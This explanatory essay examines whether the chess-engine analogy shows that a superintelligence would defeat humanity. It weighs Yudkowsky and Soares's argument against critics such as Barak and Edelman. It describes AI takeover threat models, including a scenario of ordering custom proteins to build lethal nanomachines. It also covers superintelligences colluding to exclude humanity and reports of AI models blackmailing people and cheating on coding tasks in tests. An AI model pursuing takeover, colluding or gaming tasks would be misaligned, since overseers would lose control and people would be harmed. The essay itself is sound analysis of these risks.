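# Can anyone foresee how a superintelligence would win? The chess-engine analogy and its critics

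## Chess engines and the question they are used to answer

People who expect a superintelligent AI to defeat humanity are often asked how it would do so, and the chess-engine analogy is a reply to that question. They use "superintelligence" to mean an AI that far outperforms the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and "defeat" usually means a takeover, in which AI systems gain control of the future against humanity's will. The question is fair, since someone who cannot describe a workable route to a takeover seems to have little reason to expect one. The reply is that anyone who plays a strong chess engine, a program that chooses moves by searching ahead and scoring the positions it reaches, knows they will lose even though they cannot name the moves that will beat them.

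Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give a short version of the chess argument in *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their example is Stockfish 17, a free chess engine that runs on an ordinary computer. They point out that a person would have to play chess at least as well as Stockfish to predict its moves, but needs to know only which side is much stronger to predict the winner. They then apply this to AI systems that steer events in the real world, arguing that the smarter the system, the harder it is to foresee what it will do and the easier it is to foresee that it will reach its goal. How far the argument extends from chess to the real world depends on what a chess engine does and why it wins.

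### How an engine chooses a move

Given a position, an engine lists the legal moves, then the opponent's possible replies to each, then its own replies to those. These branching sequences of moves form the search tree. Each move by one side is a ply, and the depth of the search is the number of plies. At the end of each branch, the engine scores the position with a formula called an evaluation. The simplest evaluation counts material, with a pawn worth 1 point, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9.

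The engine then works backwards from these numbers, assuming that both sides play their best. Suppose White has two candidate moves. After the first, Black has two replies, which lead to positions worth +3 and −2 to White. After the second, Black's replies lead to +1 and +0.5. The engine assumes Black will pick the reply that is worse for White, so the first move is worth −2 and the second +0.5, and it plays the second.

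The difficulty is the size of the tree. A typical position offers about 35 legal moves, so a search four plies deep covers about 1.5 million positions, and a search 14 plies deep would cover about 4 × 10²¹. Engines avoid most of this work by pruning. In the example, once the engine has found that the second move is worth +0.5, a single reply worth −2 is enough to reject the first move, so it can skip the other reply. In the best case, pruning reduces a 14-ply search to about 130 billion positions.

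Researchers long disagreed about whether brute-force search was the right approach. According to Regan's *Chess and Informatics* (2017), some were still trying to write human chess knowledge into programs in the 1970s, but most of the field had switched to brute force by 1980. In 1990 Feng-hsiung Hsu, who later designed Deep Blue, and his colleagues forecast that a machine examining a billion positions a second would search 14 to 15 plies deep and play far better than any human. At that speed, it could examine 130 billion positions in about two minutes, roughly the time a tournament player spends on a move. Hsu's group acknowledged that their machine "reaches the same ends by different means" rather than imitating human thought.

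Depth also sets the engine's horizon, which in this debate means how far ahead a prediction, plan or goal reaches. Past the horizon the engine has only its evaluation, which can be badly wrong. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)*, an essay by a chess player, gives an example. White has extra pieces but no way through a blocked position, and Black can hold the draw by moving the king back and forth. Stockfish scores the position as winning for White until its search reaches the fifty-move rule, under which a game is drawn after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. Such positions are rare, and the engine still beats every human. The essay uses the example to argue that an AI with obvious blind spots could still win a fight for control of the future.

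### From Deep Blue to Stockfish 19

In 1968 David Levy, an International Master, bet the AI pioneers John McCarthy and Allen Newell $1,000 that no computer would defeat him within ten years. He won the bet in 1978 by beating the program Chess 4.7 by 4.5 points to 1.5, but he lost one game, the first that any master had lost to a computer. Ten years later, as Regan recounts, programs were beating grandmasters. IBM then built Deep Blue, a supercomputer with 480 custom chess chips. The world champion Garry Kasparov beat it 4–2 in 1996 and lost the rematch 3.5–2.5 in 1997.

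That was a narrow result, and for a few years afterwards matches between champions and programs ended in draws. The last major match took place in 2006, when Vladimir Kramnik, then world champion, lost to a program on a commercially available computer, and there has been little reason to hold another since. In 2020 the Stockfish developers estimated that their program, running on an ordinary four-core processor, would break even with the human champion if the champion had a thousand times as much thinking time, for example two hours against about seven seconds.

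The way engines evaluate positions has also changed. In 2017 the AI company DeepMind presented AlphaZero, which learned chess entirely by playing against itself and beat the Stockfish of the time after less than a day of training. Stockfish's developers added a neural network to its evaluation in 2020, which raised its rating by about 130 points, according to Doggers in *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger*. In 2024 they deleted the last hand-written evaluation rules. Stockfish now combines a very fast search with a neural network that evaluates positions.

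The current version, Stockfish 19, came out on 5 September 2026. The Stockfish team measured a gain of up to 44 points over its predecessor. They trained the network on hundreds of billions of positions scored by a network from Leela, a rival engine built on AlphaZero's approach. In volunteer tests of chess with shuffled starting positions, Stockfish 18, Reckless, Torch and Leela were within 21 points of one another (Banks, *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, 2026). The best humans are far weaker than all of them. Magnus Carlsen leads the December 2026 list with 2804, his lowest rating since 2010, and Fabiano Caruana and Hikaru Nakamura are 12 points behind him (ChessBase, *FIDE ratings*, 2026).

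### What a rating gap means

These numbers are Elo ratings, after Arpad Elo, the physicist and chess master who devised the system in the United States in the 1950s. The World Chess Federation, FIDE, adopted it from 1971. A rating means nothing on its own. Only the difference between two ratings matters, and it gives the expected score of player A against player B:

expected score of A = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rb − Ra)/400))

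Ra and Rb are the two ratings, and a win counts 1, a draw one half and a loss 0. After each game the system raises or lowers a player's rating in proportion to the difference between the actual and expected scores. In the formula, every 400 points of rating difference multiplies the odds by ten.

Carlsen's record rating of 2882 is about 800 points below the 3700 that the fortress essay gives for Stockfish. With an 800-point gap, the exponent for the weaker side is 800/400 = 2, so its expected score is 1/(1 + 100), or about 1 point in 100 games. Because top players draw so often, that point would almost certainly come from two draws rather than one win.

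An amateur rated 1100 is 2,449 points below Stockfish 14, which is rated 3549. The exponent is then 6.12, and 10 to that power is about 1.3 million, so the amateur's expected score is about 1 in 1.3 million. The true figure is probably even lower, since at that gap a bug in the program is more likely to make Stockfish lose than anything the amateur does.

Both results need some caution because humans and engines hardly ever meet in rated games, so the two groups have separate scales and nobody can say exactly how they line up. Pohl (2026), an independent tester who plays engine versions against each other in runs of 3,000 games, maintains that engine chess has had no realistic human Elo numbers since the programs became superhuman. He fixes Stockfish 19 at 3905 on his own scale, while the CCRL volunteers put Stockfish at about 3650 on their main list. With Carlsen rated 2804, the Elo formula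 gives him 1 point in 131 games using the CCRL figure and 1 in about 570 using Pohl's. The ratings show that the engine would win by a wide margin, but not exactly how wide, so they cannot support an argument that treats "1 in 1.3 million" as a measured quantity.

### Who argues what

Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of extinction from superintelligent AI, and Soares, its president, defend the analogy. They call the player's state of mind Vingean uncertainty, which means being unsure what a more capable agent will do while being confident of the result. The *Deep Blue* entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia that Yudkowsky helped to create, appears under that heading, and Deep Blue is the stock example in the argument that a stronger mind wins by moves nobody can foresee. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, and Ben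 Edelman, then a doctoral student there, wrote the main reply in 2022, an essay against the picture of AI taking over by playing "3-dimensional chess". They argue that the real world is too unpredictable for superior long-range planning to help as much as it does in chess. Later critics have challenged the chess example itself. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* grants that AlphaZero would easily beat all the world's grandmasters combined, but concludes that superintelligence is not omnipotence. Others have played Stockfish at material odds, a handicap in which the stronger player starts with one or more pieces missing, and found that an amateur with an extra queen usually wins.

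### What is special about chess

Most of the disagreement is about five features of chess: fixed rules, a full view of the board, equal forces, a single opponent and unlimited practice.

The rules of chess are fixed and fully known to both players, so an engine has a perfect simulator of the game. It can try a move, see exactly what position would result, then reset and try another. Its only remaining uncertainty comes from limited computation. Yudkowsky and Soares make this point in a footnote on the If Anyone Builds It website. They write that the rules determine every possible game, but no mind or engine can follow all the consequences, and the stronger player knows more of them. Faster search or better evaluation always reduces that kind of ignorance. Much of the world is different. The weather is chaotic, meaning that tiny initial differences grow exponentially, so detailed prediction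 fails after a limited time and a bigger computer extends the forecast by only a few days. The two sides disagree about how much of politics, war and economics behaves this way. The absence of fixed rules can also favour the stronger mind, which may find kinds of action that its opponents did not know were possible.

Both players also see the whole board, so an engine never has to guess where the enemy queen is or use moves to find out. But governments and companies keep secrets, and trying to uncover them would take time and might expose the AI.

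Chess players start with the same sixteen pieces each, so skill decides nearly everything. A newly built AI would not start level with humanity, because people own the data centres it would run on, the power stations that feed them and all the armies. It might still start from a strong position if people had already handed it a large part of the economy, so defenders and critics of the analogy disagree about the starting position as well as the value of skill.

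A chess player has one opponent, and whatever one side wins the other loses. The players alternate moves, so an engine that calculates a million times faster than a person still gets only one move for each of the person's. In a real conflict, an AI could act many times before anyone responded. It would also face many opponents, including states, companies and possibly other AI systems. It might win some of them over, and others might unite against it. A chess engine's training does not prepare it to act repeatedly before a response or to deal with several opponents.

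The largest difference between chess and a takeover may be the chance to practice. AlphaZero became superhuman by playing itself, with no penalty for losing. Pohl needs five days to run 3,000 games between two versions of Stockfish, and Stockfish's developers accept a change to the program only after it has held up in long series of test games. Each game starts from a fresh board. An AI could rehearse parts of a takeover this way, such as breaking into a copy of a computer network, but not the whole, because no one has a simulator of eight billion people and their institutions. A failed attempt would also warn the opponents.

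## The case that a stronger mind wins by moves nobody can foresee

The idea that nobody can foresee a stronger mind's moves began as a problem in writing fiction. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, had in mind a sequel to his story "Bookworm, Run!" that would be about the first human with amplified intelligence, but he never wrote it. When he once tried something similar, the magazine editor John Campbell sent a rejection letter that began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* opens with Vinge's account of this. He concluded that every writer who tries to portray an intelligence greater than their own meets the same difficulty, and that anyone trying to foresee history would meet it too once such intelligences existed.

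Writers can make a character seem smarter than themselves by spending a month on a remark the character makes in a second, or by letting the character guess correctly about a plot the writer has already worked out. But they cannot give the character a better plan than any they could find themselves.

Vinge concluded that the world would then "pass beyond our understanding". Yudkowsky and his colleagues at MIRI agree that people cannot predict what a smarter agent will do, but they reject the conclusion that people can know nothing about it. They call this intermediate position Vingean uncertainty.

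### Why nobody can predict the moves

Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* states that less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones wherever perfect play is out of reach. Suppose an amateur could predict Deep Blue's next move in every position. The amateur could then play Kasparov as well as Deep Blue does, by making the moves Deep Blue would make. Amateurs are not that strong, so there must be positions in which they cannot predict Deep Blue's move.

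The argument rules out only predictions accurate enough to let an amateur play as well as Deep Blue. An amateur will still guess many of its moves correctly, because some are forced and others are obvious recaptures.

Another objection, from a reader of the Arbital page, is that Deep Blue is a program, so a patient person could work through its instructions with pencil and paper and find its exact move. That is true in principle, so the rule applies to people working without machine aid. The condition matters because someone who checked one position a minute without sleeping would need roughly 250,000 years to get through the 130 billion positions of a well-pruned 14-ply search and find a single move.

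Deep Blue's programmers built a machine that played chess better than they did, so they could not predict its moves, although they knew how it chose them and that it would try to win. This limit on prediction interests MIRI partly because it also applies to anyone who approves the design of a more capable system, and to an AI that designs its own successor. They cannot check the new system's actions one at a time beforehand. They can only reason about all of its actions at once, for example by showing that it will take no action without first establishing that the action serves the intended goal. MIRI calls this kind of reasoning Vingean reflection.

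### RandomBlue

Arbital uses an imaginary player called RandomBlue to show how ignorance about the moves can go together with confidence about the result.

Suppose an amateur playing Deep Blue writes down a probability for every legal move before each of its turns. The forecast can be crude and still be well calibrated, which means that events given a 5 percent chance happen 5 percent of the time. Giving each of 20 legal moves 5 percent meets that standard. Now suppose a second machine, RandomBlue, picks each move at random according to the amateur's probabilities. The amateur assigns the same probabilities to both machines' moves, but expects to lose to Deep Blue and to do much better against RandomBlue. If all 20 moves have an equal chance, RandomBlue plays with no skill, and any beginner can beat it.

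The amateur should draw opposite conclusions from an unlikely move depending on which player makes it. Suppose the amateur gives a 2 percent probability to a move that appears to throw away a bishop. If RandomBlue plays it, the amateur learns nothing new about the move, because the random draw did not depend on whether the move was good. It still looks like a mistake, and the amateur should expect to win sooner. But Deep Blue plays a move only when its search has rated that move above all the others, so the 2 percent was the amateur's estimate of the chance that the search would rate the sacrifice highest. If Deep Blue plays it, the amateur should conclude that the sacrifice works for some reason they have missed, and that their own position is worse than they thought.

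Two players can look identical on each turn and still play very differently over a whole game, because the amateur's list covers one move at a time and mistakes add up. Suppose the list gives a 5 percent chance on each turn to moves that are serious blunders. RandomBlue will then make at least one blunder in about 87 percent of 40-move games. The amateur gives those moves a chance because they cannot tell which strange-looking moves are blunders. Deep Blue usually identifies the blunders and avoids them. A person with unlimited power to calculate would work out Deep Blue's move exactly, and a RandomBlue built from that person's list would play the same game as Deep Blue. Arbital attributes the gap to the amateur's lack of logical omniscience, the ability to see everything that follows from what one already knows.

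Yudkowsky used an earlier version of the example in *Expected Creative Surprises*, a blog post of 24 October 2008. There the random player drew from his own guesses about Kasparov's moves. He wrote that it would sometimes make dreadful moves that the real Kasparov would never make, such as opening by pushing the king's knight's pawn two squares. A reader pointed out that if Yudkowsky was sure of this, he should give the move zero probability, and then the random player would never make it either. The reader is right about that sentence, but the example still works, because a weak player cannot be sure which odd moves a champion would reject and has to give them all some probability. Another reader asked what would happen if Kasparov supplied the probabilities himself. That random player would be extremely strong, and one using a perfect player's probabilities would be perfect. How badly RandomBlue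 plays therefore depends on how much the person who supplied its probabilities knows about chess.

A further comment on the same post is a bigger problem for anyone who treats surprise as a sign of danger. An opponent who picks moves at random is also unpredictable, and the more its moves surprise a competent player, the surer that player becomes of winning. Yudkowsky distinguishes creative unpredictability from the "noisy unpredictability" of a random number generator, a distinction that *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) uses as an epigraph. Applying it requires already knowing which kind of opponent one faces, which can't be learned from surprising moves.

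### What a forecast of victory needs

A day later, in *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky asked where this knowledge comes from. He imagined Kasparov playing Mr. G, a grandmaster well below championship level. Yudkowsky's own chess was too weak to tell the two apart. To guess either man's next move, he would pick the best move he could find, so his guess would be the same for both. This left the question of what he believes when he believes that Kasparov is the better player. He answered that the belief is a forecast of how the game will end. He puts more probability on a win for Kasparov than on a draw or a win for Mr. G, and the result can prove him wrong.

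In his other example, which has no opponent, a friend drives him to the airport through a city he does not know. He cannot predict any of the turns, but he is confident enough of arriving to get into the car. He said this confidence depends on the friend wanting him to catch the flight, being a good enough planner, and knowing the city well enough to drive in it. He described this last condition as a relation between the friend and the city, so the same driver might fail in a different city.

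Readers disputed how remarkable any of this was. One compared it to a thermostat set to 20 degrees. Anyone can predict the room's temperature but not when the heating will switch on, because that depends on the weather and how many people are in the room. The reader saw no mystery in Kasparov's case either, since his record of beating ordinary masters leads people to expect him to do it again. The comparison also suggests that such predictions have a limit, because on a cold enough night the heater runs continuously and the room still gets colder.

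Another reader asked whether gravity was a genius too, since a pinball ends up in the hole whatever path it takes. The RandomBlue example helps separate the two cases. A machine that drew every bounce at random from a spectator's probabilities would still drop the ball in the hole, so the spectator can predict the outcome without knowing anything about goals. To predict that Kasparov will win, the spectator needs to know the probabilities of individual moves and also that Kasparov is trying to win and is good at it.

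The two halves of the argument therefore need different support. If one side is stronger, it follows almost by logic that its moves are unpredictable. The claim that the stronger side will win is an induction from a track record, and it needs evidence about how strong each side is in the contest in question. Kasparov could not foresee all of Deep Blue's moves in 1996 or in 1997, but he won the first match and lost the second. In both years the programmers knew that the machine would try to win, but not whether it would succeed. Today's confidence in chess engines came later, from a very large number of games.

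Nobody has built a superintelligence, so no comparable record exists for one. Those who expect humanity to lose argue instead from other contests, such as those between humans and other animals, advanced and primitive armies, or people and game-playing programs. All of these show that a large enough advantage can be decisive, but they mix intelligence with numbers, tools and accumulated knowledge, so they do not show how much intelligence achieves on its own.

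The forecast about superintelligence is also less specific than the one about chess. Yudkowsky could predict Kasparov's result because he knew Kasparov's goal, at least "within the confines of the chess board", as he put it. But he and Soares hold that a mature AI's preferences are practically impossible to predict, so they can forecast that humanity will lose, whatever the AI turns out to want, but not which state of the world the AI will bring about.

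The argument that a superintelligence would come into conflict with humanity depends on instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will pursue many of the same means. Arbital illustrates this with a giant alien machine. An engineer who found superconducting cables inside could infer that they carried power efficiently without knowing what the power was for. Similarly, an AI with almost any large aim might want energy, materials and freedom from interference, all of which people currently control. Chess doesn't require this step because a win for the engine is a loss for its opponent. The analogy therefore illustrates how a conflict between an AI and humanity might go, but offers no evidence that one would occur.

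### Simple games and closed worlds

MIRI's own writers say the argument fails in domains simple enough for people to play perfectly. In tic-tac-toe, anyone who knows the basic strategies can force a draw even against a superintelligence, and could often predict exactly how it would play.

Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, places unforeseeable strategies at one end of a scale. An agent is cognitively uncontainable in a domain if people cannot hold all of its possible strategies in their minds, and so cannot say precisely what it can and cannot do. A strong chess program is uncontainable on the board for a novice but fully containable in the wider world, where the novice knows it will not reach out and knock the pieces over. Yudkowsky also notes that an agent can be unpredictable without being stronger, since a program may search options that people find hard to think about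 and still be less competent than they are overall.

Yudkowsky argued that even the tic-tac-toe result holds only if the machine can do nothing except play. In his example, a machine that learned to use its own transistors as a radio could get onto the internet and offer a bystander $20,000 to punch its human opponent. Every computer is part of the real world, which is far more complicated than any game it runs.

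He then described a stronger condition. An agent is strongly uncontainable when it can win in ways that its opponents would not recognise as winning even if they saw the plan in advance. Someone in the 11th century who wanted a cooler house might understand a plan to bring in water from the river. But if the same person saw a sketch of an air conditioner with no explanation, they could not tell that it would work, because it relies on facts that nobody knew then.

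Chess cannot illustrate this stronger condition, because both players know every rule. A beginner who loses to Stockfish can replay the game with the engine's help and see why each move worked. A strong engine shows that a better calculator can win with options that were on the board all along, whereas the air conditioner involves options that one side does not know exist. Chess games cannot settle whether the world still contains many such options, or whether an AI could find them without long experiment, because those are questions about physics, biology and human psychology.

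### From Kasparov to Stockfish

MIRI's writers have used the argument for different purposes. In his two 2008 posts, Yudkowsky's opponents were human chess players, and he was explaining what it means to call something intelligent. He was not yet using chess to predict that humans would be defeated. Arbital's Deep Blue example was mainly about designers who have to trust a system whose actions they cannot list.

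On 5 June 2022, Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, in which the idea had become a warning about oversight. He argued that a powerful AI "searches parts of the option space we don't", so people cannot foresee all its options or tell from its plans whether the consequences will be good. He also argued that an AI whose plans in some domain people could fully check in advance would be much weaker than people in that domain. He cited Go, which AlphaZero mastered after about a day of playing itself, to show that human ability is not an upper limit. He also reused the air conditioner example, this time with human minds as the poorly understood domain. He argued that illusions, hypnosis and psychosis show that brains respond to some inputs in ways people cannot explain, so people should expect a superintelligence to beat them by methods that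 look like magic.

In the list, Yudkowsky also described one way an AI could win. It would order custom proteins over the internet, get an unwitting person to mix them, and from there build microscopic machines that kill everyone at once. He called this a lower bound, meaning that a superintelligence could do at least this well and would probably find something better.

The lower bound matters because "How would it win?" can be a request to predict the route the AI would actually take or to describe one route that would work. Vinge's principle is a good reason to refuse the first request but not the second. A chess player can describe many ways to lose to Stockfish, because many such games are on record. Anyone who thinks a takeover is physically impossible, or would take decades, is making the second request and deserves an argument about laboratories and factories. Yudkowsky accepted the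 need for such an argument when he offered the protein scenario. Whether his argument succeeds depends on whether those machines can be built as fast as he imagined.

Eliezer Yudkowsky used the chess engine prominently in his TIME article of 29 March 2023, where he wrote that humanity would probably suffer a total loss against a superhuman intelligence opposed to it. He compared this to "a 10-year-old trying to play chess against Stockfish 15", the 11th century fighting the 21st, and Australopithecus, an early relative of humans, fighting modern humans. All three metaphors illustrate a large gap in ability. The passage does not mention unpredictable moves, and none of the metaphors gives a reason to think that the gap between people and a superintelligence would be so large. A 10-year-old loses to Stockfish because the engine is rated thousands of points higher, and no one has measured the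 equivalent gap for a contest over the world.

Yudkowsky and Soares make the full case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Chapter 6, *We'd Lose*, covers how an AI could beat humanity in a fight, how it could threaten anyone from inside a computer, and whether it would need a long time to gain a decisive technological lead. Kraus (2025), reviewing the book for Lawfare in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, quotes its comparison of the contest to "a cavalry regiment from 1825 facing down the firepower of a modern military". The book uses Stockfish to explain how a machine can "want" something without having feelings. Stockfish defends its pieces, sets traps and wins, and Yudkowsky and Soares call that wanting to win. On the book's website, they argue that people can foresee the winner but not the moves, with Stockfish 17 as the example.

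These comparisons are not interchangeable. The cavalry regiment loses because of its weapons, and its officers might be as clever as the soldiers they face. For the cavalry comparison to apply, an AI must first turn its intelligence into better technology, which takes materials, time and access to the physical world. Stockfish needs none of these, because choosing a move and making it are the same thing in chess.

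### Whether the contest resembles a game the AI has mastered

Most critics accept that people could not predict a superintelligence's moves, but they doubt that we can learn much from chess about winning a struggle for control of the world. *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, in the newsletter Understanding AI, calls chess a poor model for the real world, partly because players have full information, simple rules and equal starting forces.

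The reviewer also points out that a person who runs a copy of the same chess engine and plays the moves it recommends has about an even chance against it. In a world with many AI systems, the question would then be whether the best AI is far more capable than humans advised by the second-best. The reviewer expects rival laboratories to catch up within months, leaving little time for one system to pull far ahead.

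Yudkowsky's reply is that a copy of Stockfish gives honest advice because it has no interest in who uses it, while an AI with aims of its own might not. In *AGI Ruin* he predicted that 20 superintelligences with different goals would cooperate with one another and leave humanity out. According to Kraus, the book's website adds that people would not know how to steer any of these systems well enough to keep it on humanity's side. If that is right, the copies do not help. But the reply assumes that nobody can build a trustworthy adviser, which is the main dispute in AI safety. Kraus answers that some advisers could refuse to collude even if they were not perfectly aligned.

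Gaining power is a separate problem. The review gives the example of Enrico Fermi and Alan Turing, who helped the Allies win the Second World War. Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill kept control of their countries because the scientists' ideas were of no use until governments had enriched uranium and intercepted messages on a vast scale. The example shows that intelligence needs resources, but it is weaker evidence about an agent trying to take power, since neither Fermi nor Turing was trying to, and both were only somewhat cleverer than the people they worked for.

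The reviewer also sees a tension between two of the book's claims. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that nobody, however clever, could have predicted particular results of evolution such as the peacock's tail. They also guess that a superintelligence would need less than a week to "crack the secrets of DNA" and could then design living things for its own purposes. The reviewer argues that if living systems are that hard to predict, even a superintelligence would have to run slow experiments. The two claims do not strictly contradict each other, because an engineer can design something that works without being able to predict what evolution would have produced. But Yudkowsky and Soares need a separate argument for their confidence that it would take less than a week, because the chess analogy cannot support that estimate.

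Those who hold this view also reply, more broadly, that the differences between chess and the world favour the stronger mind. It has no advantage at tic-tac-toe and an overwhelming one at chess, so they argue that it should have a greater one still in a domain as complicated as human society. But complexity alone does not give it an advantage. A lottery draw is physically far more complicated than tic-tac-toe, and cleverness does not help in picking the numbers. A stronger mind gains from complexity only if there are patterns that it can find and its opponents cannot, and if it can act on them before chance makes them useless. A domain can have more of these patterns and also be more subject to chance. How the two balance in war, business or politics is an empirical question, which comparing simple games with harder ones cannot settle.

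### Whether the forecast can be wrong

Critics sometimes object that if nobody can say how an AI would win, nothing could ever show the threat to be unreal. The usual source for this objection is Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu's *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), but their main target is the book's theory that training produces AI systems with alien motives. They argue that nobody can test this theory if it makes predictions only about future superintelligences and none about earlier systems.

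Yudkowsky and Soares cite cases in which AI models blackmailed people in tests, cheated on coding tasks or praised Hitler. Barnett and colleagues reply that such behaviour is all too human, since Hitler was a person, and so supports a theory of human-like drives better than a theory of alien ones. They also reject the argument that the friendly behaviour of current AI models tells us little about their real aims. By that reasoning, they write, a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, and nobody should believe that without specific evidence.

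The charge of untestability has less force against the chess argument itself. Vinge's principle does not need a test, because it follows from the meaning of "stronger". The forecast that humans would lose is conditional, and a superintelligence that openly tried to take control and failed would count against it. In practice, though, if the forecast is right, the decisive test would leave nobody able to learn from it. The opposite forecast, that people would stay in charge after a superintelligence arrived, is no easier to check today, because both forecasts are compatible with the same systems appearing first. This does not make either forecast false, but it makes great confidence in either hard to justify. Yudkowsky told the journalist Kevin Roose that he had a 99.5 percent chance of dying at the hands of AI, and Kraus fairly calls such confidence premature.

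The charge applies more clearly to the one place where the book gets specific, its story of how an AI called Sable goes from the end of its training to conquering the Earth. Kraus finds parts of the story implausible, including a laboratory that does no real safety testing and a plague that nobody ever connects with AI. Yudkowsky and Soares can reasonably answer that the story is an illustration and not a forecast, but then it cannot count as evidence for their case.

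The most useful part of the dispute is about whether there will be intermediate stages between harmless AI and a superintelligence that could win. Chess engines improved over decades in which losing did people little harm, so everyone could watch and adjust their forecasts. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people can't learn this way with a superintelligence, because they can test methods of control only while the AI is too weak to kill them, and those methods must then work the first time it is strong enough. Barnett and colleagues expect a long period in which AI systems are like Microsoft, hard to shut down but unable to conquer the world, and they think people will be able to see and correct problems during it.

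If such a stretch exists, the forecast can be tested piece by piece. AI systems that far outperform people on measured tasks would compete with human institutions that have more money, more staff and better information, in markets, elections or the defence of computer networks. Repeated wins by the AI systems would support Yudkowsky and Soares, and repeated losses would count against them. Even without such a stretch, researchers can measure some of the relevant abilities in current systems.

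## The case against "3-dimensional chess"

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (November 2022), Barak and Edelman denied that a superhuman AI would win control of the world through "3-dimensional chess", their term for strategies too deep for people to follow. They still accepted much of what defenders of the chess analogy usually have to argue for. They expected AI to overtake people within a few decades at software engineering, hacking, marketing, visual design and at least some parts of science. For the sake of argument, they also granted that someone will build a single system far better than any human in many fields.

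Barak and Edelman also posted the essay on LessWrong, a forum where many people who expect an AI takeover write. In a note there, they described it as somewhere between a collaboration and an argument with each other, and said its views were closer to Barak's than to Edelman's.

Barak and Edelman start with the pocket calculator. NASA employed people as "computers" until the 1960s. A $10 calculator now does sums that no person can, and nobody fears that it will take over. Barak and Edelman admit that chess engines are more worrying. The best human player adds nothing to a modern engine's play, and nobody fully understands how a system like AlphaZero chooses its moves. AlphaZero also learned by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts itself according to the reward, so it will give up something valuable now to win later. People who expect an AI takeover worry about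 a system that would do the same in the real world, with aims that humans do not share.

### People with AI on their side

When a grandmaster plays a chess engine, an unaided human faces a machine. Barak and Edelman think this is the wrong contest to imagine, because people will use every tool they have, including AI. They ask instead whether an AI with its own long-range strategy would beat people who have powerful AI tools.

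They therefore divide AI systems by the kind of goal they pursue. A short-term AI has a goal that people can judge from a finished piece of work, such as a computer program, a scientific paper or a bridge design. A long-term AI pursues a strategy over years that nobody can judge with confidence until it has run its course. Picking shares to earn the most by next week is a short-term goal, and raising a company's market value over a decade is a long-term one. Winning a game of chess counts as short-term, so Stockfish is a short-term AI however many moves ahead it searches. Short-term AI can also act in the world, for example by driving a car or trading shares.

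Barak and Edelman credit an agent with a goal if, in hindsight, pursuing that goal is the simplest explanation of what it did, whatever the agent is like inside. Chess experts often cannot say why AlphaZero makes a move, but by the end of the game they can usually work out what it was trying to achieve.

Barak and Edelman also say that engineers, architects and artists have short-term goals, while the leaders of companies and countries have long-term ones. A reader of Barak's blog objected that this gets many jobs the wrong way round. The mathematician Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the three-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, and it was not obvious that the outline was useful until Grigori Perelman turned it into a proof. Many company heads worry mainly about the next quarter, and many politicians about the next election. The objection doesn't refute the distinction between short-term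 and long-term goals, but it weakens any evidence that sorts people by occupation, including the Swedish figures that Barak and Edelman rely on.

### Why they say a takeover needs two hypotheses

Barak and Edelman argue that AI could take control only if two hypotheses are both true. Hypothesis 1 is that someone will build a powerful AI with long-term goals. Hypothesis 2, which is much stronger, is that in several key domains only AIs with long-term goals will be powerful, so any country or company that used only AIs with short-term goals would fall far behind.

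Barak and Edelman think Hypothesis 1 is not enough because a hostile AI would face the humanity of its own time, not today's. Suppose it is brilliant at breaking into computers. If short-term AI is just as good at finding and repairing security holes, defenders can use it, and the hostile AI's remaining advantage is its strategy. If superhuman strategy is worth little, the two sides are close to even. The hostile AI therefore needs some ability that people cannot get from an obedient tool, and Hypothesis 2 is that such abilities exist. Barak and Edelman picture the contest as one between two firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, and the other made up entirely of AI.

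A reader on LessWrong replied that an AI with no advantage in long-range planning would instead use short plans in which it does have an advantage, such as breaking into as many computers as possible at once. Barak's view was that attackers and defenders would keep hunting for the same flaws, with both sides using AI tools. That would not help if the attackers moved before the defenders had repaired anything, so his argument requires defenders to be using good tools early.

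Barak and Edelman say in a footnote that in the 1990s and 2000s, a person working with a chess engine could consistently beat an engine playing alone. They know of no major tournament for such teams since AlphaZero, presumably because the human would now add nothing. A person can still get an even chance against an engine by copying its moves, so this does not refute their argument, but the engine is then making all the decisions. Another LessWrong reader asked how easily a "human with AI advisor" turns into an AI with a human attached. A third replied that people would trust a human-led group more, which is an advantage to anyone seeking power.

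### Six claims against Hypothesis 2

Barak and Edelman make six claims, all meant to cast doubt on the idea that only long-term AIs will be powerful.

Claim 1 is that skill at processing information brings diminishing returns as the time horizon lengthens, because many real systems are chaotic and at some point even the best forecaster does no better than a simple rule of thumb. The whole case depends on this claim, because if it is wrong, an AI with a superhuman strategy has an advantage over its opponents.

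Claim 2 is that people may be able to extract short-term parts from a powerful long-term system that are just as useful as the whole. Barak and Edelman cite research that finds meaningful components inside neural networks, and the ideas from AlphaZero that improved Stockfish. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who works on making AI systems pursue the aims people intend, wrote the most detailed reply to the essay. He argued that nobody knew how to do this even in principle, and that the chess example did not look like a success. He was right about the example, because Stockfish's developers did not cut their neural network out of AlphaZero. AlphaZero also has a short-term goal by Barak and Edelman's own definition, so it cannot show that anyone can extract short-term parts from a long-term system. Edelman conceded that extraction would more likely than not be extremely hard. Barak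 thought it might be unnecessary, since developers would probably train their systems on short-term goals from the start.

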